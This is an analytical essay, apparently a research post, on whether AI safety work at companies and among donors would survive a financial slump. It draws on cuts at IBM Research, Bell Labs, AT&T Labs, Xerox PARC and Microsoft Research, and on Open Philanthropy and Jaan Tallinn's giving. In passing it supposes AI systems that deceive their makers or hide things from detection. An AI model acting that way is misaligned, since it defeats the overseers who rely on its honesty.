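Google DeepMind is the best counterexample to the claim that companies cut safety teams first. Its main team for AGI safety and alignment grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, even though its parent company, Alphabet, cut about 12,000 jobs, 6% of its workforce, in January 2023. However, Alphabet was still very profitable, and the team was small enough that a few dozen hires would increase its size by a large percentage.

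Microsoft's broader responsible AI group grew after the company closed its ethics and society team. It had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI at least part of the time in May 2023, and about 400 by the end of the year.

Safety also has some commercial value. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that rival companies became more interested in a practice after candidates cited it as a reason for turning them down. He thinks customers sometimes have a similar effect. The argument about recruits is more convincing, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In a slump they would compete less, and this protection for safety work would weaken.

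Business customers care whether an AI system leaks their data or deletes their files, and a supplier with a poor record may lose contracts. But they mostly pay for filters, security and reliable behaviour. A bank choosing between two models has little reason to favour the company that studies whether its future systems might deceive their makers. Commercial pressure would therefore tend to protect the safety work closest to the product and leave longer-term research exposed to cuts.

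The law has a similar bias. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce severe risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with $10bn in revenue, that is up to $300m, more than the $200m safety budget in the earlier example. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. Its penalties are at most $1m per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

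Neither law sets a minimum research budget. A company could satisfy both with a competent testing group and a few lawyers, and still close the team that studies how models work internally. Legal duties make a complete collapse of in-house safety work unlikely, but they protect the work that companies would find hardest to do without anyway.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading companies took safety measures that cost far more than keeping a safety team. OpenAI stopped part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the decision. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from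 rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI also began to monitor its models much more closely, which it estimated took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Spending on this kind of monitoring rises and falls with the amount of activity monitored, so it would shrink in a slump even if the company stayed just as careful. Counting it as safety spending would make a company's cuts in a downturn look worse than they were.

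Anthropic went further without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that would let a thief run it. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

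The staff transfers may matter more than the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and security, and is now moving over 100 more. On the low estimate of about 160 safety researchers, the latest transfer could enlarge that group by more than 60%. The actual increase in researchers will be lower, since some of these people will work on security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic could also reverse the transfer with a single decision.

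Anthropic lost time rather than cash from the delay. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost progress, and customers can still use the existing models. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because it had raised $81bn in its listing eleven days earlier, on top of the $122bn it already held. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though in such a volatile fortnight this is weak evidence that investors approved. At least they didn't punish the company, which should make the next such decision easier.

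Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. A company with $200bn can accept a six-week delay. Delaying would be much harder if revenue were falling and bills for unused computing capacity were coming due, because each week would bring the company closer to needing new investors.

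Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He was talking about the speed of AI development, but his concern applies equally to budgets. Anthropic and OpenAI paused voluntarily, and neither has made a binding promise to spend a particular amount on safety when it has less money.

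## What happened to corporate research labs in earlier technology downturns

Older technology companies have run research labs through long slumps of a kind that no leading AI company has yet faced. In the twentieth century, the firms that dominated telephones, computers and photocopiers each funded a lab where scientists could spend years on problems with no product in mind. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, owned Bell Labs, which produced the transistor and the laser. Like a safety team, such a lab cost its owner money immediately, while much of the benefit went to other people.

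Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who left IBM's lab in 1995, described in Communications of the ACM how these labs tend to rise and fall. A company gains a near-monopoly and can afford broad, long-term research. Then the market changes, the company loses its dominance, and managers put more urgent business first. The table shows five labs whose owners cut research and development (R&D), though some owners needed the money far more than others.

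| Lab | Period | Cut | Owner's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Research | 1993–95 | Budget down 22% | Record losses; about 20% of all staff going |
| Bell Labs (Lucent) | 1999–2001 | Researchers down from about 1,200 to 600 | Falling sales and debts to pay; half of all staff going |
| AT&T Labs | 1999–2002 | Company R&D down from $550m to $254m | Disastrous investments in cable TV and wireless |
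| Xerox PARC | December 2001 | 40 of 265 posts, then separation from Xerox | Losing money |
| Microsoft Research Silicon Valley | September 2014 | The whole lab, about 50 researchers | Profitable |

### IBM Research in the early 1990s

IBM had built its fortune on mainframes, and by 1992 it was losing customers to makers of smaller computers. In October it reported a quarterly loss of almost $3bn, its worst ever, and its chief executive resigned the following January. His successor, Louis Gerstner, considered dividing the research division among IBM's business groups, according to MIT Technology Review's *Into the Big Blue Yonder*. A good first meeting with the head of research, James McGroddy, persuaded him to keep it whole. McGroddy then cut his $550m budget by about $120m over two years.

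IBM cut its research division less deeply than the rest of its R&D. Gerstner took nearly $2bn out of a total R&D budget of $5.1bn, so everything outside the research division, mostly product development, lost about 41%. Companies evidently don't always cut research first.

IBM planned deeper cuts to long-term work than to the division as a whole. Physics Today's *IBM Cuts Research in Physical Sciences at Yorktown Heights and Almaden* (1993) reported plans to cut the number of physicists doing physics by a third, from about 330 to 220, and total research staff by about 18%. If the 20% cut in IBM's workforce is used as a proxy for its fall in income, the pass-through was about 1 for the division and 1.7 for physics. McGroddy told staff that "disconnected research", meaning basic research unrelated to IBM's products, could take up no more than 3% of research spending. Managers encouraged many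 physicists to move into work such as software development.

At least one abandoned project survived because a researcher ignored the decision to drop it. When IBM ended a line of semiconductor research, Bernard Meyerson carried on with borrowed equipment and favours from colleagues, and by the end of the decade IBM expected the resulting chips to bring in $1bn a year. A safety researcher would find this harder to do, because experiments on large models need processors and managers can see who is using them.

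By 1999 the division's budget was larger than its old one, and its staff was back to about 3,000. Physics had not recovered in the same way. Cherry Murray, who ran physical sciences at Bell Labs, said that IBM had lost half of its physicists and that "when you do that, what you had is gone". She worked for a competitor, but Vardi, who had been at IBM Research, also thought it never fully recovered from those years. When a company restores a research budget, it may not spend the money on the work it stopped.

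### Bell Labs and AT&T Labs after the telecoms boom

The American government broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984. In the mid-1990s AT&T split again, and its equipment business became a separate company, Lucent, which took Bell Labs. AT&T kept some of the computer scientists and mathematicians and opened AT&T Labs. By 2001 both AT&T and Lucent were in serious trouble.

Lucent's shares began to fall in early 2000, and a year later its debt was the more pressing problem. In 2001 eWeek calculated that debt payments and running costs could use up all of Lucent's cash by the end of the year. Lucent responded by spinning off its chip and component business as Agere and selling its fibre-optics division. By October 2001 Bell Labs had about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks*. Agere had taken 275 of those who left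 and the fibre business about 50, so more than half of the lost researchers had moved with the businesses. Agere soon laid off about a third of its workforce, including many of the former Bell Labs scientists.

Lucent's head of research, William Brinkman, said the company would keep spending 12% to 13% of its revenue on R&D. A budget set as a share of revenue falls when revenue falls, so the promise did not protect the lab from the slump. An AI company's pledge to spend a set share of revenue on safety would have the same weakness.

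The slump explains only a small part of what happened to basic physics at Bell Labs. The lab had 300 to 400 people doing research in the physical sciences in the late 1970s, about 110 shortly before the crash and about 60 in 2001. Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008) reports that four scientists remained in its fundamental physics department by August 2008, after Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel. The company replied that its fundamental science had moved to other fields. The crash accounts for roughly 50 of the 350 or so people lost. The end of the monopoly probably did more harm, and the decline continued after the market recovered and may still be going on. Fierce Network's *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts* reports a former president's estimate that the present owner has cut a staff of 1,200 by nearly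 half.

AT&T's lab declined faster. According to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004), the company laid off about 200 scientists in January 2002, nearly half of its core research staff. Before the crash, about 80% of its research had gone into projects expected to take eight to ten years. Afterwards, the lab aimed to finish projects in 18 to 24 months.

Then the people AT&T had wanted to keep began to leave. Peter Shor, who had shown how a quantum computer might break strong encryption, went to MIT because he felt isolated after so many colleagues had left. Lorrie Faith Cranor, an expert on internet privacy, had to pay her own way to present a paper, and later left for Carnegie Mellon University. The number of people laid off therefore understates how much a lab loses. If a safety team of 100 loses 40 people in a first round of layoffs and a quarter of the rest resign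 over the next two years, it ends up with 45.

Avi Rubin, a security researcher, said he had struggled to get permission to publish a paper on the Postal Service's vulnerability to cyberattack. A company in financial trouble has more to lose from bad publicity, which safety researchers' findings often create. Safety researchers could keep their jobs through a slump but lose some of their freedom to publish.

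### Xerox PARC and Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had developed much of what makes a personal computer usable, including windows and icons. By 2001 Xerox was losing money, and PARC's $70m budget was a burden. Xerox spent 14 months talking to more than 40 possible partners but had no firm deal by December, when it cut 15% of PARC's jobs and announced that the lab would become a separate company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xerox to Spin Off Research Center*. Xerox owned all of the new company at first and kept access to its research, CNN Money (2001) reported.

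The failed search for partners suggests that it may be hard to rescue a safety team by moving it into an independent institute. A company is most eager to share the cost of a lab when money is short, but other companies in the industry are usually short of money then too. PARC's founder, Jack Goldman, doubted that anyone would invest in basic research in that climate. PARC survived, but it turned towards commercial work, and Xerox eventually donated it to SRI, a nonprofit research institute.

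On 18 September 2014, Microsoft told the staff of its Silicon Valley research lab that the lab would close the next day, according to CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR's Letter* (2014). The lab's 50 researchers, 15 of them theorists, worked on distributed computing, privacy and security, according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014). The closure was part of a plan by Microsoft's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cut 18,000 jobs and turn the company towards mobile devices and the cloud.

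Lipton (2014), in *Microsoft Closes SVC*, linked the lab's closure to cash flow. Microsoft had a near-monopoly in PC software, and the shift to mobile computing left it less able to pay for open-ended research. Cash flow may explain the timing, but a profitable company could have found the money for 50 people. Shum wrote in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every part of Microsoft had to share the job cuts and that the research division still had more than 1,000 people. On those figures, the division lost about 5% of its staff. Vardi thought the way Microsoft made the cuts did more harm than their size, because closing a whole lab, strong performers included, showed every remaining researcher that good work would not protect their job. The recent closures of AI safety teams look more like this case than like IBM's or Lucent's.

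### Research spending over the business cycle

Famous labs that collapsed are a biased sample. US R&D not funded by the federal government, most of which companies pay for, grew by 8.6% a year after inflation between 1994 and 2000, then shrank by only 1.8% a year between 2000 and 2002. AT&T cut its R&D by more than half at about the same time, so most companies must have cut very little.

Companies in a downturn spend their savings before they cut research, mainly because research is expensive to stop and restart. Most of the money goes on skilled people, who take years to train and carry much of what they have learned in their heads. A company that dismisses them in a bad year may have to pay more for less experienced replacements in the next good one. In *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, Brown and Petersen estimated that young firms used cash reserves to remove about 75% of the swings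 in R&D that the 1998–2002 boom and bust in share issues would otherwise have caused. For example, reserves on that scale would reduce a 40% cut in R&D to about 10%.

But reserves run out. Economists studying American companies around 1990 estimated that R&D fell by about 6.7% for every 10% fall in a company's internal funds, compared with 8.2% for spending on buildings and equipment. They corrected the R&D figure for companies' habit of riding out temporary shocks, so it is a better guide to a long slump than to a bad quarter.

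A company's age matters as well. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, found that cash flow and money from new shares had significant effects on R&D at young American high-tech firms but not at mature ones. The effects at young firms were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s. Philippe Aghion and colleagues similarly found that French companies able to borrow freely tended to devote a larger share of their investment to R&D in bad times, while those short of credit did not.

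The result for mature firms seems to conflict with what happened at IBM, Lucent and AT&T, which were all mature. The estimates probably describe ordinary ups and downs, whereas these three companies had lost large parts of their markets or made ruinous investments. A company can also keep its total R&D spending steady while moving money from research to products. *Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) tested this using census data that separate the two, comparing companies that had to refinance their debts during the 2008 financial crisis with companies that did not. The first group cut R&D more, and almost all of the extra cut fell on basic and applied research, while product development hardly changed.

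Research spending falls in recessions even at firms that seem to have no trouble borrowing, so lack of money isn't the only reason. The Chicago Fed's *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?* (2005) points this out, and notes that researchers' time costs a company less in lost sales during a slump. Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, offers an explanation. An innovation earns extra profit only until rivals build on it or copy it, so companies want to have it ready when customers are spending freely. They concentrate their research in booms, even when society would gain if they did more of it in slumps. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, found support for this. R&D followed demand more closely in industries whose products go out of date quickly, as AI products surely do.

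Downturns may have only a modest effect on corporate research. Crouzet and Eberly (2026) find that R&D spending moves only mildly with the economy, far less than spending on equipment and buildings. They suggest that uncertainty, which rises in most recessions, may encourage companies to experiment more.

Companies have also withdrawn from science in good times. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that large American companies published less and less research from 1980 onwards but kept patenting. According to Time's *Like Building Refrigerators*, one reason is that universities and older labs had produced so much science that a company could profit from small improvements alone. An AI company could likewise wait for others to publish safety research.

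### How well safety research fits the pattern

If one company publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding something, every rival can use it. This makes safety research resemble the work that IBM and AT&T cut most. Tests that customers or regulators require are closer to product development, which companies protected in 2008. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's result therefore supports the earlier suspicion that a funding squeeze would spare testing and cut longer-term work.

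Project length would matter less for safety research than it did at AT&T, because many safety experiments take months and would easily have met AT&T's target of 18 to 24 months. But they would not have met AT&T's other requirement, that projects help the business.

Anthropic and OpenAI are young firms, whose research depends most on outside finance, while Alphabet and Meta are mature. Anthropic holds far more cash relative to its costs than most young firms can build up. But the firms in Brown and Petersen's study could use their reserves to keep researchers employed, while Anthropic would also have to use its reserves to pay for its computing contracts. It might protect its researchers for a year or two and then have to cut quickly.

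Pass-through to a safety team at an AI company with ample cash would plausibly be close to zero at first. If the slump lasted and the company's survival came into doubt, IBM's experience suggests a pass-through of about 1 for the whole team and perhaps 1.5 to 2 for its least commercial work. These estimates are very rough because they are based mainly on what happened to physicists at one company.

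Barlevy's argument is also a reason to be less hopeful that AI companies would lend their idle processors to safety teams in a slump. Research is often cheap in recessions, but companies have mostly failed to take advantage of this.

### Where the researchers went

Most of the scientists who left these labs continued their work elsewhere. Those from AT&T went to universities, Google, Microsoft and the American military's research agency. Michael Kearns, who had led a group of about 15 AI researchers at AT&T, wrote to a reporter in 2005 that AI in New Jersey had largely collapsed but that the field was thriving. The departures from PARC hurt Xerox far more than they hurt computing. PARC's alumni founded Adobe and 3Com, and Charles Simonyi took its word-processing ideas to Microsoft, where they became Word.

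The teams broke up. Stan Williams, who had left Bell Labs for Hewlett-Packard, compared splitting a lab to pulling apart spaghetti, because some of the noodles always break. Kearns said that a university department that hires one AI researcher is less likely to hire another the next year, while AT&T had been willing to hire 15. Safety research that needs a large group and a large model would suffer most if its team were split up.

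How quickly researchers found new jobs depended on the market. AT&T's machine-learning group took many months to disperse in 2001 and 2002, whereas Yahoo's researchers already had strong offers when Yahoo made cuts a decade later, according to a blog post in Communications of the ACM. When Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley lab, Welsh (2014) told worried professors that they were wrong about the researchers' prospects in industry, in *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*. The professors had a point about academic jobs. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* explains that, because the lab closed in autumn, many researchers would have to wait until the following September for one.

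IBM's physicists fared worst because other companies were cutting physics too. Physics Today predicted that for every senior researcher who won a professorship, two or three younger scientists would wait another two or three years for a permanent job. Similarly, if an AI safety nonprofit with money for ten posts fills them with experienced people from Anthropic, ten newcomers may leave the field. AT&T's scientists could turn to universities, whose income didn't depend on telecoms shares, but many of the nonprofits that might hire safety researchers rely on donors whose wealth is tied to technology.

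When some physicists left IBM, the company gave their new employers the equipment the physicists had been using, in one case a machine for growing crystals. It also let many former researchers keep using its computers and laboratories. AI companies could cheaply do something similar by letting departing safety researchers keep their access to unreleased models.

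## Safety donors whose wealth is in technology shares and cryptocurrency

Many of the nonprofits that might hire researchers from a shrinking company lab depend, directly or through intermediaries, on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple. If other donors again supply about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's money, the couple will provide about $800m of the $1bn that Coefficient expects to give for catastrophic risks in 2026. Their gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons add about $34m, bringing their share to roughly 45% of the external funding that Manifund counted. This share is an estimate because Coefficient doesn't publish the split for AI alone.

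### What Moskovitz and Tuna own

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and later Asana, which sells software for managing work. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. If the nonprofit has kept the shares, the amount they can provide for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price, but it isn't clear that any of the money is meant for safety research.

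Coefficient and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, now treat new investments similarly. According to Manifund, they said in October 2026 that by default they would donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid having a financial interest in firms affected by the policies they fund. A crash in those companies' shares would therefore reduce the malaria charity's funds rather than the safety budget.

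Outsiders have often misjudged the couple's fortune. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, an analysis of giving linked to the effective altruism movement, quotes a reply from Moskovitz in late 2022. He thought Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was about right, except that it left out some $3bn already in foundations. Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

The proportion of the couple's assets held in Meta is also uncertain, but their losses in 2022 give a rough upper limit. Meta's shares fell by about 64% that year, and the assets available for the couple's giving fell by about half. If nothing else they owned had lost value, Meta would have made up about 78% of those assets at the start of the year. Other technology shares fell too, so the true figure was lower. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Moskovitz had continued to diversify gradually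 out of Meta and was less exposed than before. How much this would help in an AI crash depends on what he bought instead, since AI companies also make up a large part of a broad share index.

### The 2022 fall in assets

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, entered 2022 planning to double its grants within a year and triple them by 2025. Technology shares then fell. The table shows how its assets and grants changed.

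| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available assets (end of 2021 = 100) | 100 | Just over 50 | About 75 by March 2024 | No figure | No figure |
| All grants | About $400m | Over $650m | Over $750m | No figure | Over $1bn |
| Technical AI safety grants | No figure | $62m | $43m | $46m | $157m |

(The technical figures for 2022 and 2023 leave out grants for evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do, so they aren't strictly comparable with the later ones.)

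Total giving rose by more than 60% in the year that assets halved. Open Philanthropy had been giving away much less than it could afford, so it absorbed a large loss and still expanded, though by less than it had planned.

The way Open Philanthropy chose what to cut matters for AI safety. It sets a "bar", the least good that a dollar must do for a grant to be worth making, and raises the bar when it has less money. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) explains why raising the bar cuts funding for some causes more than others. Suppose a bednet charity does 1,100 units of good per dollar with its first $10m and 1,000 with its next $10m, because it can do nearly the same work in another district. A research charity does 2,000 units per dollar with its first $10m but only 500 with its next $10m, because it runs out of good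 people to hire. If the bar rises from 950 to 1,050, the bednet charity loses half of its $20m, while the research charity loses nothing because its second $10m was already below the bar.

Open Philanthropy followed this logic in 2022. It had tentatively planned to give $500m that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help poor people. In July, with assets down about 40%, it reduced that to $350m. The cut would have been deeper if GiveWell hadn't found more good projects than expected.

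Doubling the 2021 total would have meant about $800m of grants, with $500m for GiveWell's charities and $300m for everything else. Open Philanthropy actually gave about $650m, with $350m going to GiveWell's charities and about $300m to everything else. In the first year of the slump, the entire $150m shortfall therefore fell on global health rather than AI safety.

The pressure reached AI safety in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and the field lost another large donor. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to its "longtermist" work, which covered AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. During the pause, which lasted only about a month, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund.

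Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that about 40% of the money it had granted would clearly have passed the new bar, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions. His best guess was that 55% would have passed in total. He expected to discontinue more grants than usual, but expected overall longtermist spending to stay flat or rise because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

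### How much of the loss reached safety research

Total giving in 2022 was about 19% below plan after a loss of nearly 50%, a pass-through of about 0.4. The pass-through was 0.75 for GiveWell's charities, based on the 40% loss known in July, and close to zero for everything else.

The second year looks worse for safety. Berger wrote that grants for catastrophic risks, which include AI, hadn't grown much in 2023. He also estimated that the set of projects worth funding had been growing by about 50% a year. If the budget would otherwise have grown at that rate, keeping it flat left it a third smaller than it would have been, which implies a pass-through of about 0.7.

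For existing grantees, the pass-through would have been higher than either figure. If 45% of past grants by value no longer qualified, and Open Philanthropy had applied the new bar strictly at renewal, the average grantee would have lost 45% of its money on a 50% fall in assets, a pass-through of 0.9. Total funding held up because new grantees replaced old ones, but many people can lose their jobs even when the field's budget is stable.

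None of these figures isolates the effect of the fall in share prices, because FTX's collapse also affected funding. It left more groups competing for the same money, which raised the standard for getting a grant. It also made Open Philanthropy more eager to spend on catastrophic risks, so the safety budget might have fallen further without the collapse.

Technical AI safety grants did fall, but changes in the donors' wealth don't easily explain the timing. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* used the public grants database and found that grants, excluding evaluations, fell 30% from 2022 to 2023. It projected only $10.8m for 2024, which would have been 83% below 2022. The projection may have been too low, since the database lags, and Coefficient Giving later put technical grants of all kinds at $46m for 2024. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $63.6m for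 that year, using a wider definition of AI safety. Still, the low point came when the couple's assets had been recovering for a year or more.

A shortage of grantmakers is a better explanation. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. After the technical team issued a detailed call for proposals in early 2025, its grants more than tripled within the year. Large multi-year grants also make the annual figures uneven, so a low figure in the database may only mean that large grants were recorded the year before.

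A pass-through of 0.4 to 0.7 over the first two years is therefore a reasonable guess for 2022, with wide error. The next fall could cut spending more sharply. In early 2023 Karnofsky thought longtermist spending could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the available capital within about 20 years, but that margin has probably shrunk. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* described Good Ventures as nearing the rate of spending its founders would need to give everything away in their lifetimes, and Good Ventures has since decided to spend faster.

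Safety research has also become better able to absorb large sums, as bednet programmes can. Coefficient is trying to create organisations that can do this, and a safety group that buys more computing power can spend its second $10m almost as easily as its first. This is good for the field while money is plentiful, but it leaves more grants only just above the bar for funding, so a small rise in the bar would rule them out.

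Global health could again take the first cuts. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1bn, having set aside only $175m for the year in December 2025. GiveWell attributed the December commitment partly to growth in Good Ventures' assets, so giving rises as well as falls with wealth. It is unclear whether Coefficient would reduce a firm commitment as readily as it reduced a tentative plan in 2022.

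If Good Ventures' assets halved again and its giving fell by half that percentage (a pass-through of 0.5), safety and other catastrophic-risk work would lose about $200m of the estimated $800m a year it gets from the couple. That is more than the roughly $160m that all the funders in Manifund's table other than Coefficient gave in total in 2025. However, an AI crash would probably not halve a more diversified fortune.

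### Jaan Tallinn and the price of ether

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded work on AI risk for many years (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2026). He holds cryptocurrency and stakes in start-ups, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists him among Anthropic's early investors. An outside estimate from before the recent boom put his fortune at about $900m, but it may be much larger now.

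Few donors have tied their giving to an asset price as openly as Jaan Tallinn. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The table compares the amount given by this formula with what he gave and with the totals of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his main channel. The prices for 2022, 2023 and 2025 are approximate market lows.

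| Year | Lowest ether price | 20,000 ether at that price | Tallinn's own grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718 | $14.4m | $22m | No figure |
| 2022 | About $900 | About $18m | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | About $1,190 | About $24m | No figure | $33m |
| 2024 | $2,100 | $42m | $51m | $41m |
| 2025 | About $1,400 | About $28m (pledge over) | No figure | $35m |
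| 2026 | No figure | Pledge over | No figure | $64m |

Basing the pledge on the lowest price made it surprisingly steady. Ether lost about two thirds of its value during 2022, yet the minimum rose because the 2021 low had come in January, before most of that year's boom. Tallinn also gave more than the minimum, exceeding it by 53% in 2021 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*) and by 21% in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*).

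His giving has risen and fallen with the price of ether, but by less. Between 2021 and 2024, ether's yearly low rose by 192% and his grants rose by 132%, a ratio of about 0.7. In 2025, the low was a third below that of 2024 and the fund's total fell by about 15%, a ratio of about 0.4. But ether recovered strongly later in 2025, so he may not have felt poorer when he made the grants. With so few years to compare, the relationship could easily be a coincidence.

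The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total nearly doubled in 2026 because Moskovitz added $29m, an increase unrelated to cryptocurrency. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round run for Tallinn alone, and the $34m he gave through the fund in 2026 roughly matched that entire round. His contribution did not grow much even though Anthropic's value had risen sharply, perhaps because he could not sell his shares or preferred to give elsewhere. He also offered $10m to Lightcone Commons and at least $5m for a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's safety, which would bring his 2026 total to about $49m, close to what he gave in 2024.

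Now that Tallinn's pledge has ended, no public formula sets a minimum for his giving. He promised at least $10m to the fund's 2025 round, which then recommended $34.3m, so he could have given 70% less and still kept his promise. The fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14m to $28m, but it recommended $63m. Grantees who budget for as much as they received last year are relying on money that the donor hasn't promised.

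### Other individual donors

The remaining donors disclose less, and their exposure is mostly guesswork.

- **Macroscopic**, a Swiss nonprofit, isn't looking for donations, which suggests that it has substantial assets of its own. It also invests in companies in the areas it funds. If many of those are AI start-ups, a fall in private valuations would reduce its budget. Its $100m for 2026 is only an upper limit, which is easy to lower.
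- **Longview Philanthropy** mainly advises wealthy people on their giving, so its exposure is that of its clients. It offers advice to people who give at least $1m a year. Its AI safety giving more than doubled in 2025, and growth that fast could mean that a few new clients account for much of the money.
- **Schmidt Sciences** spends the money of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Their fortune runs to tens of billions of dollars, much of it from Google shares. The foundation's AI safety budget is so small by comparison that a crash wouldn't force a cut. The programme's leader left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and that may matter more than share prices.
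- **Jan Beckers** founded BIT Capital, a German firm that invests in technology, so a slump could hurt both his savings and his business. His €50m pledge to the GTR AI Safety Fund works out at €7m to €17m a year, depending on how quickly he pays it. The promise is in euros and doesn't shrink with the market, although he could slow down without breaking it.

Cryptocurrency donors have also made sudden gifts, as well as promises that came to little. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, received about $665m in cryptocurrency from Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin. A charity that sells donated cryptocurrency at once is safe from later falls in its price. But the money doesn't necessarily reach other groups quickly, and the institute's list of grants for 2025 comes to $7m. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed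 McCaleb, announced $20m a year for AI safety. Manifund found little sign that this had happened, and the plan has disappeared from the fund's website.

### Dependence on a few people

Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of leaving the field in any year, whatever the market does. With 100 equal donors, the field would lose about 5% of its money every year, which new donors could replace. With one donor, it would probably lose nothing for years and then lose everything. The average loss is the same, but the second case is harder to plan for. AI safety is between these two cases because one couple provides nearly half of the money. A sudden change in their views could do more damage than a bad year for technology shares.

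In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas of work that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and it stopped planning to enter new ones. In a comment on *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. With annual grants of $750m, the cut came to less than $40m, but a group working in one of those areas could lose most of its income. Good Ventures still planned to increase its giving overall, so it did not withdraw for lack of money.

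Coefficient's professional staff are only a partial safeguard, because they recommend grants but Moskovitz and Tuna have the final say. Berger wrote in 2024 that the couple had become more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

Smaller funds give applicants only a partial alternative, because their money often comes from the same couple through Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy). A single Coefficient grant provided $25.6m of the $71m that BlueDot Impact has raised. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

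The clearest case is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both rely on Tallinn and Moskovitz. When Lightcone Commons announced its first round in July, the offers on its tentative donor list totalled about $24m, including $10m from Tallinn and about $5m from Moskovitz. The round has since nearly doubled, and its site no longer shows how much most donors gave.

Tallinn's $10m also depended on others contributing $10m. On the July figures, the other donors had offered about $14m, including $5m from Moskovitz. If he had withdrawn and nobody had replaced his money, their total would have fallen to about $9m, Tallinn's condition would have failed, and the round could have lost $15m. Matching offers like this encourage others to give in good times, but in a slump they mean that one donor's withdrawal can lead to another's.

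The two funds also share some evaluators. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and both are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. If a group loses its grant from one fund because a donor or evaluator no longer favors its work, the other fund may turn it down for the same reason.

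## Charitable money held as shares in Anthropic and OpenAI

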